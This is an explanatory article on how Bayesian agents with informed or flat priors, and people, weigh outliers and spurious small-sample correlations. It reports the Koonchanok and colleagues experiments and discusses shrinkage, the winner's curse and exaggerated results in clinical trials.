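# How people and Bayesian agents weigh extreme data, with and without a prior

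## Outliers, spurious samples and Bayesian updating

Anyone who estimates how two things are related from a few observations has to decide how far surprising data should change the estimate. Suppose a doctor has long thought two symptoms were unrelated, then sees seven patients in whom they rise and fall together. The doctor could conclude that the symptoms are linked, attribute the pattern to chance, or settle somewhere in between. Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory for combining earlier beliefs with new data, is the standard formal way to decide. It specifies exactly how much weight to give the earlier belief and the new data.

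Researchers often use Bayes' rule as a standard for assessing human judgement. In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) compared people with two Bayesian agents, one that started from each person's stated beliefs and one that started with no beliefs. How well the people and the agents do depends a good deal on what kind of surprise the data contain.

### One odd point, or a whole odd sample

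An outlier is a single data point far from the pattern that the others form. A spurious sample is a whole sample whose pattern differs greatly from the truth, usually by chance. Writers often confuse the two. The two invented samples below illustrate the difference, each with the first-name and surname lengths of seven people. Koonchanok and colleagues used these lengths as a pair with no plausible relationship. The last column gives the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship and reaches 1 or −1 when the points lie exactly on a sloping line.

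| Letters in first name | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in surname, sample with an outlier | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 0.61 |
| Letters in surname, spurious sample | 7 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 0.79 |

The upper sample has a correlation of 0.61, but the first six people alone show none. The seventh has a surname of 21 letters, perhaps because that person typed a full name into the surname box.

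Nobody stands out in the lower sample, and deleting any one of the seven people leaves the correlation between 0.66 and 0.86. The correlation arose by chance and every entry may be accurate, so checking the points one at a time will not reveal the problem. Someone might doubt the correlation because they know, from outside the sample, that there is no good reason for long first names to go with long surnames. By contrast, someone who knew nothing about names could spot the 21-letter surname by comparing it with the other six.

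A sample can contain an outlier and also be spurious. The outlier in the upper sample makes that sample spurious, but an equally strange surname paired with a six-letter first name, in the middle of the range, would have left the slope of the best-fitting line at zero. Koonchanok and colleagues measure how misleading a sample is by its extremeness, ΔR, the sample correlation minus the correlation expected from the true model. If name lengths are really unrelated, ΔR is about 0.61 for the upper sample and 0.79 for the lower one. ΔR does not distinguish an extreme correlation produced by one person, as in the upper sample, from one produced by seven, as in the lower.

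### How often chance produces a correlation

Spurious samples are much more common than most people would guess, at least when samples are small. For two unrelated, normally distributed variables (ones that follow the familiar bell curve), there is an exact way to work out how often a correlation of a given size turns up. HELM's *Correlation* (2008), a workbook for engineering students, sets out the method. From a correlation r in a sample of n pairs, compute

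t = r√(n−2) / √(1−r²)

and look the result up in a table of Student's t-distribution with n−2 degrees of freedom. The t-distribution is a bell curve with somewhat fatter tails, and the degrees of freedom set how fat they are. The table below applies the formula to a correlation of 0.5. Its last column, from the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r*, shows the size that chance alone reaches in one sample out of twenty.

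| Pairs in the sample | t when r = 0.5 | Chance of a correlation of at least 0.5, in either direction | Size that 5% of samples reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.29 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 15 | 2.08 | 6% | 0.51 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 0.5% | 0.36 |

Someone who checks twelve unrelated pairs of variables, with seven observations of each, should expect about three to show a correlation of 0.5 or more. A correlation as strong as the 0.79 in the spurious name sample is rarer, but chance still produces one in 2% to 5% of samples of seven. HELM gives an example with seven readings from an electric motor. Their correlation is 0.46, which looks like a noticeable upward trend on a chart, but t is 1.158. The usual 5% test requires 2.571, so the sample gives very little evidence of a relationship.

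The same noise affects estimates of relationships that do exist. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) note that a correlation of 0.40 among 25 people has a 90% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.65. In one online study, they tracked the correlation between two questionnaire scales, "hope of power" and "fear of losing control", as participants came in. It was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after 274. In their simulations, a typical correlation in personality research settled to within about 0.1 of the true value at a sample size close to 250. According to the notice with the corrected code, nicebread's *corEvol*, a misplaced parenthesis had put that margin on a different scale from the one intended. The two scales are nearly the same for weak correlations, so the figure remains close to 250, far above samples of 7, 15 or 30.

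### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian agent treats the true relationship as an unknown quantity, θ (theta). Before seeing the data, the agent has a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, called the prior and written p(θ). The prior is higher for values the agent finds more plausible.

The likelihood, written p(x | θ), is the probability of the observed data x under each possible value of θ. The data stay fixed while θ varies. People easily mistake the likelihood for the probability that θ has a certain value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls the term an "unfortunate, but now unavoidable" choice, since "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing in everyday speech.

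Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the belief that results:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) · p(θ) / p(x)

The multiplication determines how probable the values of θ are relative to each other, and the denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose an agent thinks θ is either 0 or 0.5, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and then sees a sample that is six times as probable if θ is 0.5 as it is if θ is 0. Multiplying 0.9 by 1 and 0.1 by 6 gives 0.9 and 0.6, which rescale to 60% and 40%. The agent now thinks a real relationship is much more likely than it did before, but still thinks there probably isn't one. If it had started at 50% for each value, the same sample would have made it about 86% sure of the relationship.

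That second starting point is a small example of a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible beforehand. When p(θ) is the same everywhere, it drops out of the multiplication and the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. A flat-prior agent therefore learns from the sample alone, whereas an informed agent starts from a substantive prior.

A prior that is flat for some quantity is not flat for its square, its square root or its logarithm. For this reason, *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) calls the defence of flat priors as neutral "misleading, even dishonest". Suppose someone knows only that a correlation lies between 0 and 1. A flat prior on the correlation gives a 50% chance that it exceeds 0.5. But many researchers prefer to use the squared correlation, the share of the variation in one variable that a straight line on the other accounts for, and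 a flat prior on that gives a 75% chance that the correlation exceeds 0.5. The choice between these priors makes little difference with plenty of data, but it may matter with only seven points.

### The weight on the data

Bayes' rule takes an especially simple form when both the prior and the likelihood are normal. Let the prior have its centre at m and standard deviation τ, so that τ is small for an agent with firm opinions. Let the sample yield an estimate x with standard error s, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a third, and its peak lies where the pull from each side balances:

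(x − θ) / s² = (θ − m) / τ²

Solving for θ gives the posterior mean, which is the agent's new estimate:

estimate = w·x + (1−w)·m, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The weight on the data, w, is the share of the final estimate, between 0 and 1, that comes from the sample rather than the prior. Noisy data (large s) lower w, and a vague prior (large τ) raises it. As τ grows without limit, w approaches 1, its value for an agent with a flat prior.

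The spurious name sample provides numbers to try this on. Its best-fitting line rises by 0.79 letters of surname for each letter of first name, with a standard error of about 0.28. Take the rounder figures x = 0.8 and s = 0.25, and give the informed agent a prior centred on no relationship, m = 0, with τ = 0.2. Then

w = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0625) = 0.39

and the informed agent's estimate is 0.39 × 0.8 = 0.31. The flat-prior agent's estimate is 0.8. Both saw the same seven people.

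The two agents also differ in how sure they are. The posterior variance is w·s², so the informed agent ends with a standard deviation of 0.16 and a 95% range from about 0.01 to 0.62. The flat-prior agent's standard deviation stays at 0.25, with a range from 0.31 to 1.29. Both ranges exclude the true value of zero, but the informed agent's barely does.

More data would bring the two estimates closer together. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so if 28 people had shown the same slope, s would be about 0.125, w would be 0.72 and the informed agent's estimate would be 0.58. The larger weight is appropriate because 28 people would rarely show such a slope by chance. An agent with a stronger prior (τ = 0.1) would have given the data from the original seven people a weight of only 0.14 and estimated a slope of 0.11.

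Sensitivity is how far an estimate moves when the data move by one unit. In the normal case it equals w, the weight on the data, which is 0.39 for the informed agent and 1 for the flat-prior agent. *The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter on Bayesian models of cognition, calls w the "signal sensitivity". If the true slope is 0 and chance raises the sample's slope from 0.4 to 0.8, the flat-prior agent's error grows by 0.4 and the informed agent's by 0.16. Koonchanok and colleagues measure sensitivity in much this way, as the rate at which an agent's error grows with ΔR. Because w does not depend on x, the informed agent discounts an extreme result by the same fraction as a moderate one.

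Low sensitivity protects an agent from spurious samples, but it also limits what the agent can learn from real ones. An agent that ignored the data would have a sensitivity of zero and learn nothing. The chapter gives the average error for a normal prior as (1−w)(m−θ). If the true slope were 0.5, the informed agent above would estimate about 0.2 on average, treating most of a real relationship as noise.

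In the sample with the outlier, each extra letter in the seventh surname raises the slope of the best-fitting line by 3/28, or about 0.11. That surname has 14 letters more than the average of the other six, which accounts for the whole slope of 1.5 (14 × 3/28). A flat-prior agent that assumes normal errors will estimate the slope as 1.5. An informed agent with the same assumption will shrink the slope toward m, possibly by a lot, but it shrinks the combined result of all seven people and cannot discount the seventh in particular.

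### What "ideal" means

In the strict sense, an ideal Bayesian agent knows the process that generated the data. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, a study of how people track changing odds, uses the word this way. Its ideal observer knows, among other things, how often the odds change. The study also tests Bayesian observers whose beliefs about how often the odds change may be wrong, and these can do worse even though they apply Bayes' rule just as faithfully. Yao and Gelman (2020) make the general point in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* that Bayesian inference is coherent "only conditional on the assumed probability model". An agent can reason flawlessly from a bad assumption and reach an unreasonable conclusion. An informed agent that takes its prior from a real person is therefore ideal only in the limited sense that it applies Bayes' rule correctly, because the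 person may have been wrong.

The assumptions have two separate parts, the prior and the model of the data. In the normal case, the prior is specified by m and τ. The model of the data includes the error distribution, which describes how far individual points stray from the true line and how often they stray very far. Someone can believe that name lengths are unrelated without assuming normal errors, and someone with no opinion about names still has to assume some error distribution to define a likelihood.

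Evans (2007), in *Comment*, distinguishes two ways a Bayesian analysis can fail. The data may be surprising under every value of θ, in which case the model of the data is at fault. Or some values of θ may fit the data well enough, but the prior put most of its probability elsewhere, which Evans calls prior-data conflict. The two samples of names illustrate these failures. With normal errors, a sample of six ordinary surnames and one of 21 letters is surprising whatever the slope. The spurious sample is a case of prior-data conflict, because a slope of 0.8 fits it well but is improbable under the prior.

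Evans would check the model of the data first. *Detecting conflicting summary statistics in likelihood-free inference* (2020) explains that if this model is inadequate, no choice of prior will make the inference sound. The natural response to an outlier is therefore to change the error distribution, for example to a heavy-tailed one, which gives values far from its centre much more probability than a normal distribution does.

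Once the model of the data has passed, one can check how surprising the sample was given the prior. Before seeing any names, the informed agent expected sample slopes to scatter around 0 with a variance of τ² + s², which is a standard deviation of 0.32. A slope of 0.8 is 2.5 standard deviations from 0, and the agent should expect a slope at least that far from 0 in about one sample in 80. That is rare enough to justify a second look at the prior, but it doesn't show whether the prior was wrong or the sample was a fluke. An agent whose prior is flat over the whole number line cannot run this check, because it had no expectation to compare the sample with.

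## The experiment that set people against both Bayesian agents

Koonchanok and colleagues wanted to know whether people are sometimes more accurate when they refuse to believe a surprising pattern, even though Bayes' rule would move them part of the way toward it. They imagine a chart in which ice cream sales and shark attacks rise together. A Bayesian agent with a prior of no relationship would still shift a little toward a positive one. A person might instead grow suspicious of the data and become more convinced that there is no relationship. That breaks Bayes' rule, but if the pattern is a fluke, the person ends up closer to the truth. The researchers expected the Bayesian agents to be more accurate overall and people to be more accurate on extreme samples.

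### How people stated their beliefs

Each trial opened with a question about two variables, such as years of education and income. The participant answered with two sliders. The relationship slider ran from negative to positive correlation and set the most likely slope, μ. The confidence slider ran from "highly uncertain" to "highly certain" and set the uncertainty about that slope, σ. Together, μ and σ define a normal prior and correspond to m and τ in the formula for the weight on the data.

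Hardly anyone knows what an uncertainty of 0.2 in a slope looks like, so the program drew it. As the participant moved the sliders, grey dots showed an imaginary sample of the kind to expect if the stated belief were true, and a fresh sample replaced it five times a second. With a high uncertainty, the trend swung around from one sample to the next. The dots came from a linear model:

y = β₀ + βx + ε

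The slope β comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The intercept β₀, which sets the height of the line, varies around 0 (standard deviation 0.1), and ε scatters the points around the line (standard deviation 0.45).

The participant then saw an actual sample, in black, beside the prediction, rated how reliable the sample seemed, and set the two sliders again. The instructions said that samples could be noisy, especially small ones, and that participants could decide "how much (or little) to adjust" their first answers.

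### Where the true answers came from

To get the true slopes they needed for scoring the answers, the researchers put 40 questions to 61 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers answered with the same sliders. For each question, the researchers used the workers' average slope as the true μ and their average uncertainty as the true σ. They kept 24 questions, of which six had a positive relationship, six a negative one and twelve roughly none. Here are three of them.

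| Variables | True slope | True uncertainty | Agreement among workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumption and stress | 0.394 | 0.166 | Low |
| Time on social media and hours of sleep | −0.422 | 0.146 | High |
| Length of first name and length of surname | 0.03 | 0.236 | High |

A computer generated every sample from these models, so "true" means true in the simulation. Nobody measured how much heavy social media users sleep. A participant who shared the common opinion therefore had nearly the right answer before seeing any data, which limits what the results can show about human judgement elsewhere.

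The last column reflects what Koonchanok and colleagues call social consensus. They calculated how widely the 61 workers' slopes varied on each question. Within each group (positive, negative and no relationship), they labelled the half of the questions with the least variation high-consensus and the rest low-consensus. They expected participants to hold stronger priors on high-consensus questions. Those priors were probably also more accurate, because when opinions vary widely, many are far from the average, which counts as the truth here.

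### The samples and the scoring

Samples had 7, 15 or 30 points. The researchers calculated the expected correlation for ΔR by averaging the correlations of 10,000 samples simulated from the true model. They left the extremeness of each sample to chance. Under the linear model, a sample can mislead by chance because its slope is far from μ or its points scatter unevenly around the line. Uneven scatter matters most in small samples, where chance correlations are most common.

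For every trial, the researchers also computed both Bayesian agents' answers from the sample the participant had seen. The informed agent took its prior from the participant's first slider settings, so it had a new prior in every trial, which was as good or bad as the participant's initial opinion.

Koonchanok and colleagues measure error as divergence, which is the estimated slope minus the true slope, as a percentage of the slider's length. The slider ran from −1 to 1, so one point of divergence is 0.02 of slope. Divergence is positive when the estimate is too high.

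### Experiment 1: accuracy on average

The researchers recruited 222 US adults through Prolific, a site that supplies participants for online studies, and screened them with basic questions about relationships between two variables. Nearly two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. Each person answered all 24 questions, for a total of 5,328 answers. There were eight questions at each sample size, four of them high-consensus. The table shows how the three kinds of agent did, with 95% intervals in brackets.

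| | Mean divergence | Spread of divergence | Rise in divergence per unit of ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.36 (−1.81 to −0.87) | 13.9 | 14.3 (12.2 to 16.5) |
| Informed agent | −1.02 (−1.38 to −0.65) | 9.8 | 18.8 (17.3 to 20.3) |
| Flat-prior agent | 0.34 (0.08 to 0.61) | 4.2 | 31.4 (30.7 to 32.1) |

All three means are close to zero. People's average of −1.36 is an error of less than 0.03 in the slope. But positive and negative errors cancel in a mean, so someone who guessed far too high half the time and far too low the other half would also average close to zero. Koonchanok and colleagues describe the negative means as underestimates of the true relationship. That fits questions where the true slope is positive, but when it is negative, an estimate that is too low overstates the strength of the relationship.

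The spread is more informative about individual answers. People's spread of 13.9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.28 in the slope. The researchers attribute much of this variation to misreading the charts and to imprecise slider settings, which don't affect a computer. The informed agent's answers varied less than people's but still reflected the differences between people's priors. The flat-prior agent's spread of 4.2 points understates its error, because the spread is measured after the statistical analysis accounts for ΔR, and most of this agent's error came from ΔR.

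The researchers predicted that the informed agent would do better than the flat-prior agent because it could draw on what participants knew, but on average it did worse. The difference came from the low-consensus questions, where mean divergence was −2.75 for people, −2.08 for the informed agent and 0.49 for the flat-prior agent. On high-consensus questions, all three were close to zero. Even with only seven points, the flat-prior agent's mean divergence of 0.82 was closer to zero than the informed agent's −1.19 and people's −1.55. Koonchanok and colleagues conclude that the participants' priors were less reliable than the samples.

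### Experiment 1: sensitivity to extreme samples

The last column of the table gives each agent's sensitivity. A positive ΔR means the sample's correlation is too high, and estimates then tend to be too high; when ΔR is negative, they tend to be too low. The flat-prior agent gives the sample full weight, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 31.4. The informed agent's sensitivity was 60% of that, and people's was 46%. If chance raised a sample's correlation by 0.4, the average estimate of the slope would rise by about 0.25 for the flat-prior agent, 0.15 for the informed agent and 0.11 for people.

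People's sensitivity rose with sample size, from 9.4 for samples of 7 to 13.3 for samples of 15 and 20.2 for samples of 30. So people trusted small samples less, as Bayes' rule prescribes. Sensitivity was lower on high-consensus questions (10.6) than on low-consensus ones (18.0).

Koonchanok and Reda (2024) describe their earlier workshop paper, *Could Humans Outshine AI in Visual Data Analysis?*, as a preliminary version of the full study. The "AI" is the same pair of Bayesian agents. The paper reports sensitivities of 13.5 for people, 18.6 for the informed agent and 31.7 for the flat-prior agent, and reports that neither agent's sensitivity changed much with sample size or consensus. This is odd for the informed agent, because Bayes' rule gives a sample of 30 more weight than a sample of 7. If the informed agent's sensitivity was indeed stable, people were much less sensitive than it was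 to samples of 7 (8.6 against roughly 18.6) but about equally sensitive to samples of 30 (19.2).

The two papers may well have used the same people, so the close match between their results is probably not independent confirmation. The workshop paper had 74 participants and 1,776 answers. In Experiment 1 of the full study, 74 people also saw scatterplots, and their sensitivity was 13.8, almost the same as the workshop figure.

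### Where people overtook the agents

The three sensitivities differ, so the ranking of the agents depends on how extreme the sample is. Koonchanok and colleagues used their statistical model to compare the size of people's average divergence with the size of each agent's at several values of ΔR.

| ΔR | Samples at least this extreme, in either direction | People and the informed agent | People and the flat-prior agent |
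|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | Agent 2.1 times closer to the truth (1.6 to 3.0) | Agent 3.8 times closer (2.6 to 5.8) |
| 0.2 | 40.7% | About equal: people 1.1 times closer (0.8 to 1.5) | People 3.0 times closer (2.3 to 3.9) |
| 0.4 | 14% | People 1.7 times closer (1.3 to 2.2) | People 4.0 times closer (3.2 to 5.1) |

When ΔR is 0, the flat-prior agent follows the sample and estimates the true slope almost exactly, while even a slightly wrong prior pulls an estimate away from it. As samples become more extreme, the flat-prior agent's error grows fastest and people's grows slowest, so people become more accurate than the flat-prior agent, and then more accurate than the informed agent.

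Koonchanok and colleagues write that a typical participant starts to outperform the informed agent at a ΔR of 0.2. The interval for that comparison runs from 0.8 to 1.5, so the two may perform equally well at that point. People clearly outperformed the informed agent at 0.4, but only about one sample in seven was that extreme. They already clearly outperformed the flat-prior agent at 0.2. Koonchanok and Reda point out that the agents remain more accurate overall because extreme samples are rarer than moderate ones.

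The ratios also make some small differences look large. The workshop paper gives the gaps in points instead. When ΔR was 0, people's divergence was 2.4 points worse than the flat-prior agent's and 1.6 points worse than the informed agent's, or about 0.05 and 0.03 in the slope. Such a small gap can produce a ratio of 3.8 because the flat-prior agent's average error was close to zero.

The human lead at 0.4 needs similar care because it concerns the average human answer, in which one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. A factor of 4.0 doesn't mean a typical individual was four times closer to the truth than the flat-prior agent. The researchers acknowledge that individual answers may be further from the truth even though people collectively read less into extreme samples.

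### Charts and confidence

A third of the participants saw scatterplots, a third saw bar charts and a third saw icon arrays. The scatterplots showed both values for every data point. The bar charts sorted one variable into ordered groups, such as low and high income, and showed the average of the other variable in each group. The icon arrays also split one variable into low and high, but showed an icon for each data point, coloured by its value on the other variable.

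People's mean divergence was closest to zero with icon arrays, at −0.49, compared with −1.52 for scatterplots and −2.06 for bar charts. The interval for icon arrays includes zero. Koonchanok and colleagues had expected scatterplots to work best, because earlier research had found that they show correlations most clearly. They suggest that icon arrays make it easier to reason about conditional probabilities, such as how common a high body mass index is among children from low-income families.

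But answers also varied most with icon arrays, with a spread of 16.7 compared with 12.3 for scatterplots and 12.5 for bar charts. The better mean may therefore be partly due to large errors cancelling out. Chart type made no clear difference to how far extreme samples misled people. Sensitivity was 13.0 for icon arrays, 13.8 for scatterplots and 16.1 for bar charts, with overlapping intervals.

The researchers compared the final setting of the confidence slider with the true σ. People were overconfident by 33.1 points, the informed agent was overconfident by 24.7, and the flat-prior agent was slightly underconfident, by 9.2.

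The size of these errors is hard to judge. Under the scoring formula, 33.1 points corresponds to 0.20 on the confidence slider, which is more than the true uncertainty for two of the three questions in the table of examples. The comparison may also be unfair to the informed agent, because its posterior narrows as it receives more data, while the true σ describes how much slopes vary from sample to sample and doesn't shrink.

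### Experiment 2: more and less uncertain relationships

The second experiment tested whether common knowledge helps most when the data are least dependable. The researchers recruited another 148 people through Prolific and showed them only scatterplots. In 12 of the 24 trials, the models had half the original uncertainty, σ, and in the other 12 they had double. For the question about names, σ was about 0.12 or 0.47. The researchers also reduced the scatter of points around the line from 0.45 to 0.3, so that σ would influence the samples more.

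One of the experiment's two predictions was that the gap between people and the agents would narrow somewhat when uncertainty was high, because people could fall back on common knowledge. This did not happen. The informed agent's average was 2.0 times closer to the truth than people's when uncertainty was low and 1.9 times closer when it was high. For the flat-prior agent, the factors were 11.7 and 13.3. Those two figures are very imprecise, with intervals reaching 122 and 226, but they show no narrowing of the gap.

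The other prediction was that high consensus would help people resist extreme samples most when uncertainty was high. The table shows people's sensitivity to ΔR in the four conditions.

| | High consensus | Low consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | 10.0 (6.2 to 13.8) | 18.1 (12.8 to 23.3) |
| High uncertainty | 15.5 (11.8 to 18.8) | 23.8 (20.0 to 27.7) |

High consensus lowered sensitivity by about 8 points whether uncertainty was low or high. Low uncertainty lowered it by 5 to 6 points whatever the consensus. The two effects added up, so this prediction failed as well. The researchers also fitted two statistical models, one in which consensus and uncertainty could influence each other's effect and one in which they could not. When they compared the models on a measure of how well each would predict new data, the simpler model, without that influence, received more than 99% of the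 weight.

### What the researchers concluded

Koonchanok and colleagues believe people use what they know about the world to filter out implausible samples. As evidence, they cite a cluster of answers to high-consensus questions that matched the true slope almost exactly, even after people saw extreme samples. But leaving the slider on a prior that was already right would also produce this cluster. The researchers say the human advantage depends on good intuitions about the subject. They also accept that some biases do harm, especially when people have an incentive to find a result, as scientists do when positive findings are easier to publish.

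They therefore argue against training analysts, or designing software, to follow Bayes' rule in every case. If a chart shows a rise in sales that an analyst finds hard to believe, the analyst may be right to give the chart less weight than Bayes' rule would and conclude that sales barely changed.

Human intuition looked less reliable in an experiment by Zgraggen and colleagues, where up to 60% of the insights that people drew from charts were false. The procedure may explain part of the difference. Everyone in the later experiments stated a belief first and then saw it beside the sample. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) found that people who stated their beliefs before seeing a chart made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries than people who didn't.

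The researchers propose that statistical software draw the conclusions from large datasets, while analysts interpret small or noisy ones on subjects where they have good intuitions. Koonchanok and Reda add that language models could help analysts put their prior knowledge into a form that statistical software can use.

A system that divided the work this way would need to estimate how extreme a sample was, which Koonchanok and colleagues recognise is difficult. ΔR depends on the true relationship, which the analyst is trying to find out. A correlation of 0.6 is extreme if the variables are unrelated but unremarkable if their true correlation is 0.6. Sample size is known in advance, but it shows only how likely an extreme sample is. The system would also have to handle the large variation between individuals, which the researchers hope better ways of recording beliefs would reduce.

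### Limits and later work

Koonchanok and colleagues note that their largest samples had only 30 points, and they expect statistical methods to have a bigger advantage with more data. The questions covered common-sense subjects rather than contested or specialist ones. The participants were probably not experts, and they saw only three kinds of chart. They also answered a fixed series of questions, whereas working analysts explore freely and choose which charts to look at, often based on their existing beliefs. The researchers call for further studies with professional data scientists and realistic tools.

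The closest later studies do not repeat the comparison. *Information sampling and Bayesian belief formation in statistical judgment* (2025) reports that a Bayesian model, when combined with a model of how people take in information from a chart, reproduced the regularities in people's judgements of correlation. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, studied how people interpret ambiguous scatterplots. When a pattern conflicted with participants' beliefs about cause and effect, they tended to explain it away, for instance by suggesting that the data were incomplete or that some unseen variable was responsible.

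## What an informed prior and a flat prior do with an extreme result

In the experiment, the participants' priors were too unreliable to make the informed agent more accurate on average than the flat-prior agent. Algebra shows how good a prior must be to help, and for which results it helps. The measure from here on is squared error, the square of the distance between the estimate and the truth. Unlike in mean divergence, overestimates and underestimates can't cancel out in squared error.

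### When the prior is right

The informed agent in the name-length example has τ = 0.2, s = 0.25 and a weight on the data of w = 0.39. If its prior is right, meaning that the true slopes over many questions scatter around m with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average squared error equals its posterior variance, w·s², which is 0.024. The flat-prior agent copies the sample, so its average squared error is s², or 0.0625. As Efron (2010) points out in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, the prior reduces the squared error by a fraction 1 − w, which is 61% here. The reduction would be 28% with 28 people instead of seven, and only 9% with 112.

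These averages cover easy and hard questions alike. For one particular true slope, at a distance d from the centre of the prior, the informed agent takes in a fraction w of the sample's noise and a fraction 1 − w of that distance:

average squared error = w²s² + (1−w)²d²

If the truth lies exactly at the centre, the informed agent's error is 0.0095, less than a sixth of the flat-prior agent's. The two agents tie when the truth's distance from the centre is d = √(2τ² + s²), or 0.38, and beyond that the flat-prior agent does better. When the prior is right, about 6% of true slopes lie that far out. So even a correct prior increases the error in exceptional cases, but it reduces the average error across all cases.

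### How wrong the prior can be

Now let the centre of the prior miss the average true slope by δ. The average of d² rises from τ² to τ² + δ², and the informed agent's average squared error becomes

w·s² + (1−w)²δ²

Setting this equal to s² and dividing by 1 − w leaves (1−w)δ² = s². Since 1 − w is s²/(τ² + s²), the break-even point is

δ = √(τ² + s²)

In the example this is 0.32, which leaves a lot of room for error. With only seven observations, someone who believed that surnames are 0.3 letters longer for each extra letter in the first name would still do slightly better on average than someone with no belief at all.

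A prior this wrong is also hard to detect. The break-even distance, 0.32, equals the standard deviation of the sample slopes the agent expects to see. At that distance, only about 16% of samples would fall more than two of those standard deviations from the prior's centre, so most samples would give the agent little reason to suspect its prior.

When a sample is extreme, the direction of the prior's error matters. An agent whose prior is centred at 0.6 will respond to a sample slope of 0.8 with an estimate of 0.68, which is little protection if the true slope is zero. Hughes and Pocock, who proposed shrinking the results of clinical trials that stop early, warned about over-optimistic priors for this reason. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* quotes the remark that their method "works best in the hands of prior specifiers who are realists ...".

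An overconfident prior, one with too small a τ, makes the agent much too sure of its answers and very slow to recognise a strong relationship. Suppose the agent uses τ = 0.1 when the true slopes vary by 0.2. Its weight on the data falls to 0.14 and its average squared error rises from 0.024 to 0.031, which is still half of the flat-prior agent's. But its 95% ranges contain the truth only about 70% of the time, and if the true slope is 0.5, its estimates average 0.07.

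### Small samples and results chosen for their size

The flat-prior agent does worst with small, noisy samples, which are the most likely to land at the top or bottom of a ranking. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an example from a study of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. They compared the number of infections in each city with the number expected from the ages of the people tested. The city with the highest rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Efron and Morris then shrank each city's rate toward the average, and shrank it more if its standard error was larger. The top city's excess fell to 3.5%. The second-ranked city had been 21% above expectation with a standard error of only 4 points, so its excess fell only to 19%, which put it first.

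Before anyone looks at the data, a flat-prior estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but an estimate picked out because it is large is more likely to be too high, since noise helped to make it large. If twelve slopes are all really zero and each is estimated with a standard error of 0.25, the highest estimate will be about 0.41 on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

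A threshold for statistical significance has the same effect. Suppose the true slope is 0.2 and researchers report only slopes at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 0.49 or more in either direction. About 13% of samples meet the threshold, and their slopes have an average size of 0.61, about three times the true slope. The informed agent, whose prior is centred at zero, would shrink that average to 0.24.

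Van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that this holds in general. The exaggeration grows as the true effect gets smaller relative to the standard error, and as the threshold rises. They also prove that if the prior is right, the bias in the size of the shrunken estimate vanishes as the threshold rises. Among results selected for their size, shrinkage therefore reduces bias as well as noise, although people usually defend it as accepting some bias in exchange for less noise.

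In a small, noisy study, an estimate needs a lot of luck, or some flexibility in the analysis, to reach significance, so the estimates that do reach it are the least trustworthy. A researcher who finds a significant effect in such a study may instead reason that the effect must be very strong to have shown up under such poor conditions. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) discusses this reasoning, which Loken and Gelman named the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy.

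With the true prior, a Bayesian estimate needs no correction for selection. Efron describes a search through 6,033 genes for ones linked to prostate cancer. The top gene had a z-value (an estimate divided by its standard error) of 5.29, which shrinkage reduced to 4.11. If 4.11 came from the true prior, it would be the right estimate whether the researchers had chosen that gene in advance or only after looking at all 6,033. But Efron had estimated the prior from those same genes, and he left open how much protection against selection remains in that case. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on online experiments at Meta, suggests that selection makes a Bayesian analysis especially sensitive to the choice of prior.

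### The case for shrinking published results

In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (2023), van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues estimated how large the winner's curse is in practice, using 23,551 trials from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical evidence. Their method doesn't require knowing each treatment's true effect. A trial's z-value is its true signal-to-noise ratio (the true effect divided by the standard error) plus random noise with a variance of 1. Removing that noise from the distribution of all the z-values leaves the distribution of the true ratios, which can serve as a prior for a typical trial.

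The true ratios were small, so most trials had low power, which is the chance that a trial will reach significance given the true effect. Researchers usually plan for 80% or 90% power, but the median was 13%, and only 12% of trials reached 80%. The table shows the consequences for trials with different P values. A P value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the treatment did nothing.

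| P value | Median exaggeration of the effect | 95% intervals that contain the truth | Chance that an exact repeat is significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 times | 94% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 times | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 times | 87% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 1.16 times | 89% | 86% |

A quarter of the trials with P values between 0.01 and 0.05 exaggerate the effect by a factor of 2.8 or more. Results just short of significance also exaggerate it, so van Zwet and colleagues call "winner's curse" something of a misnomer. The exaggeration is smallest for the most extreme P values, because some treatments have very large effects and a very large z-value is more likely to come from one of them than from luck alone.

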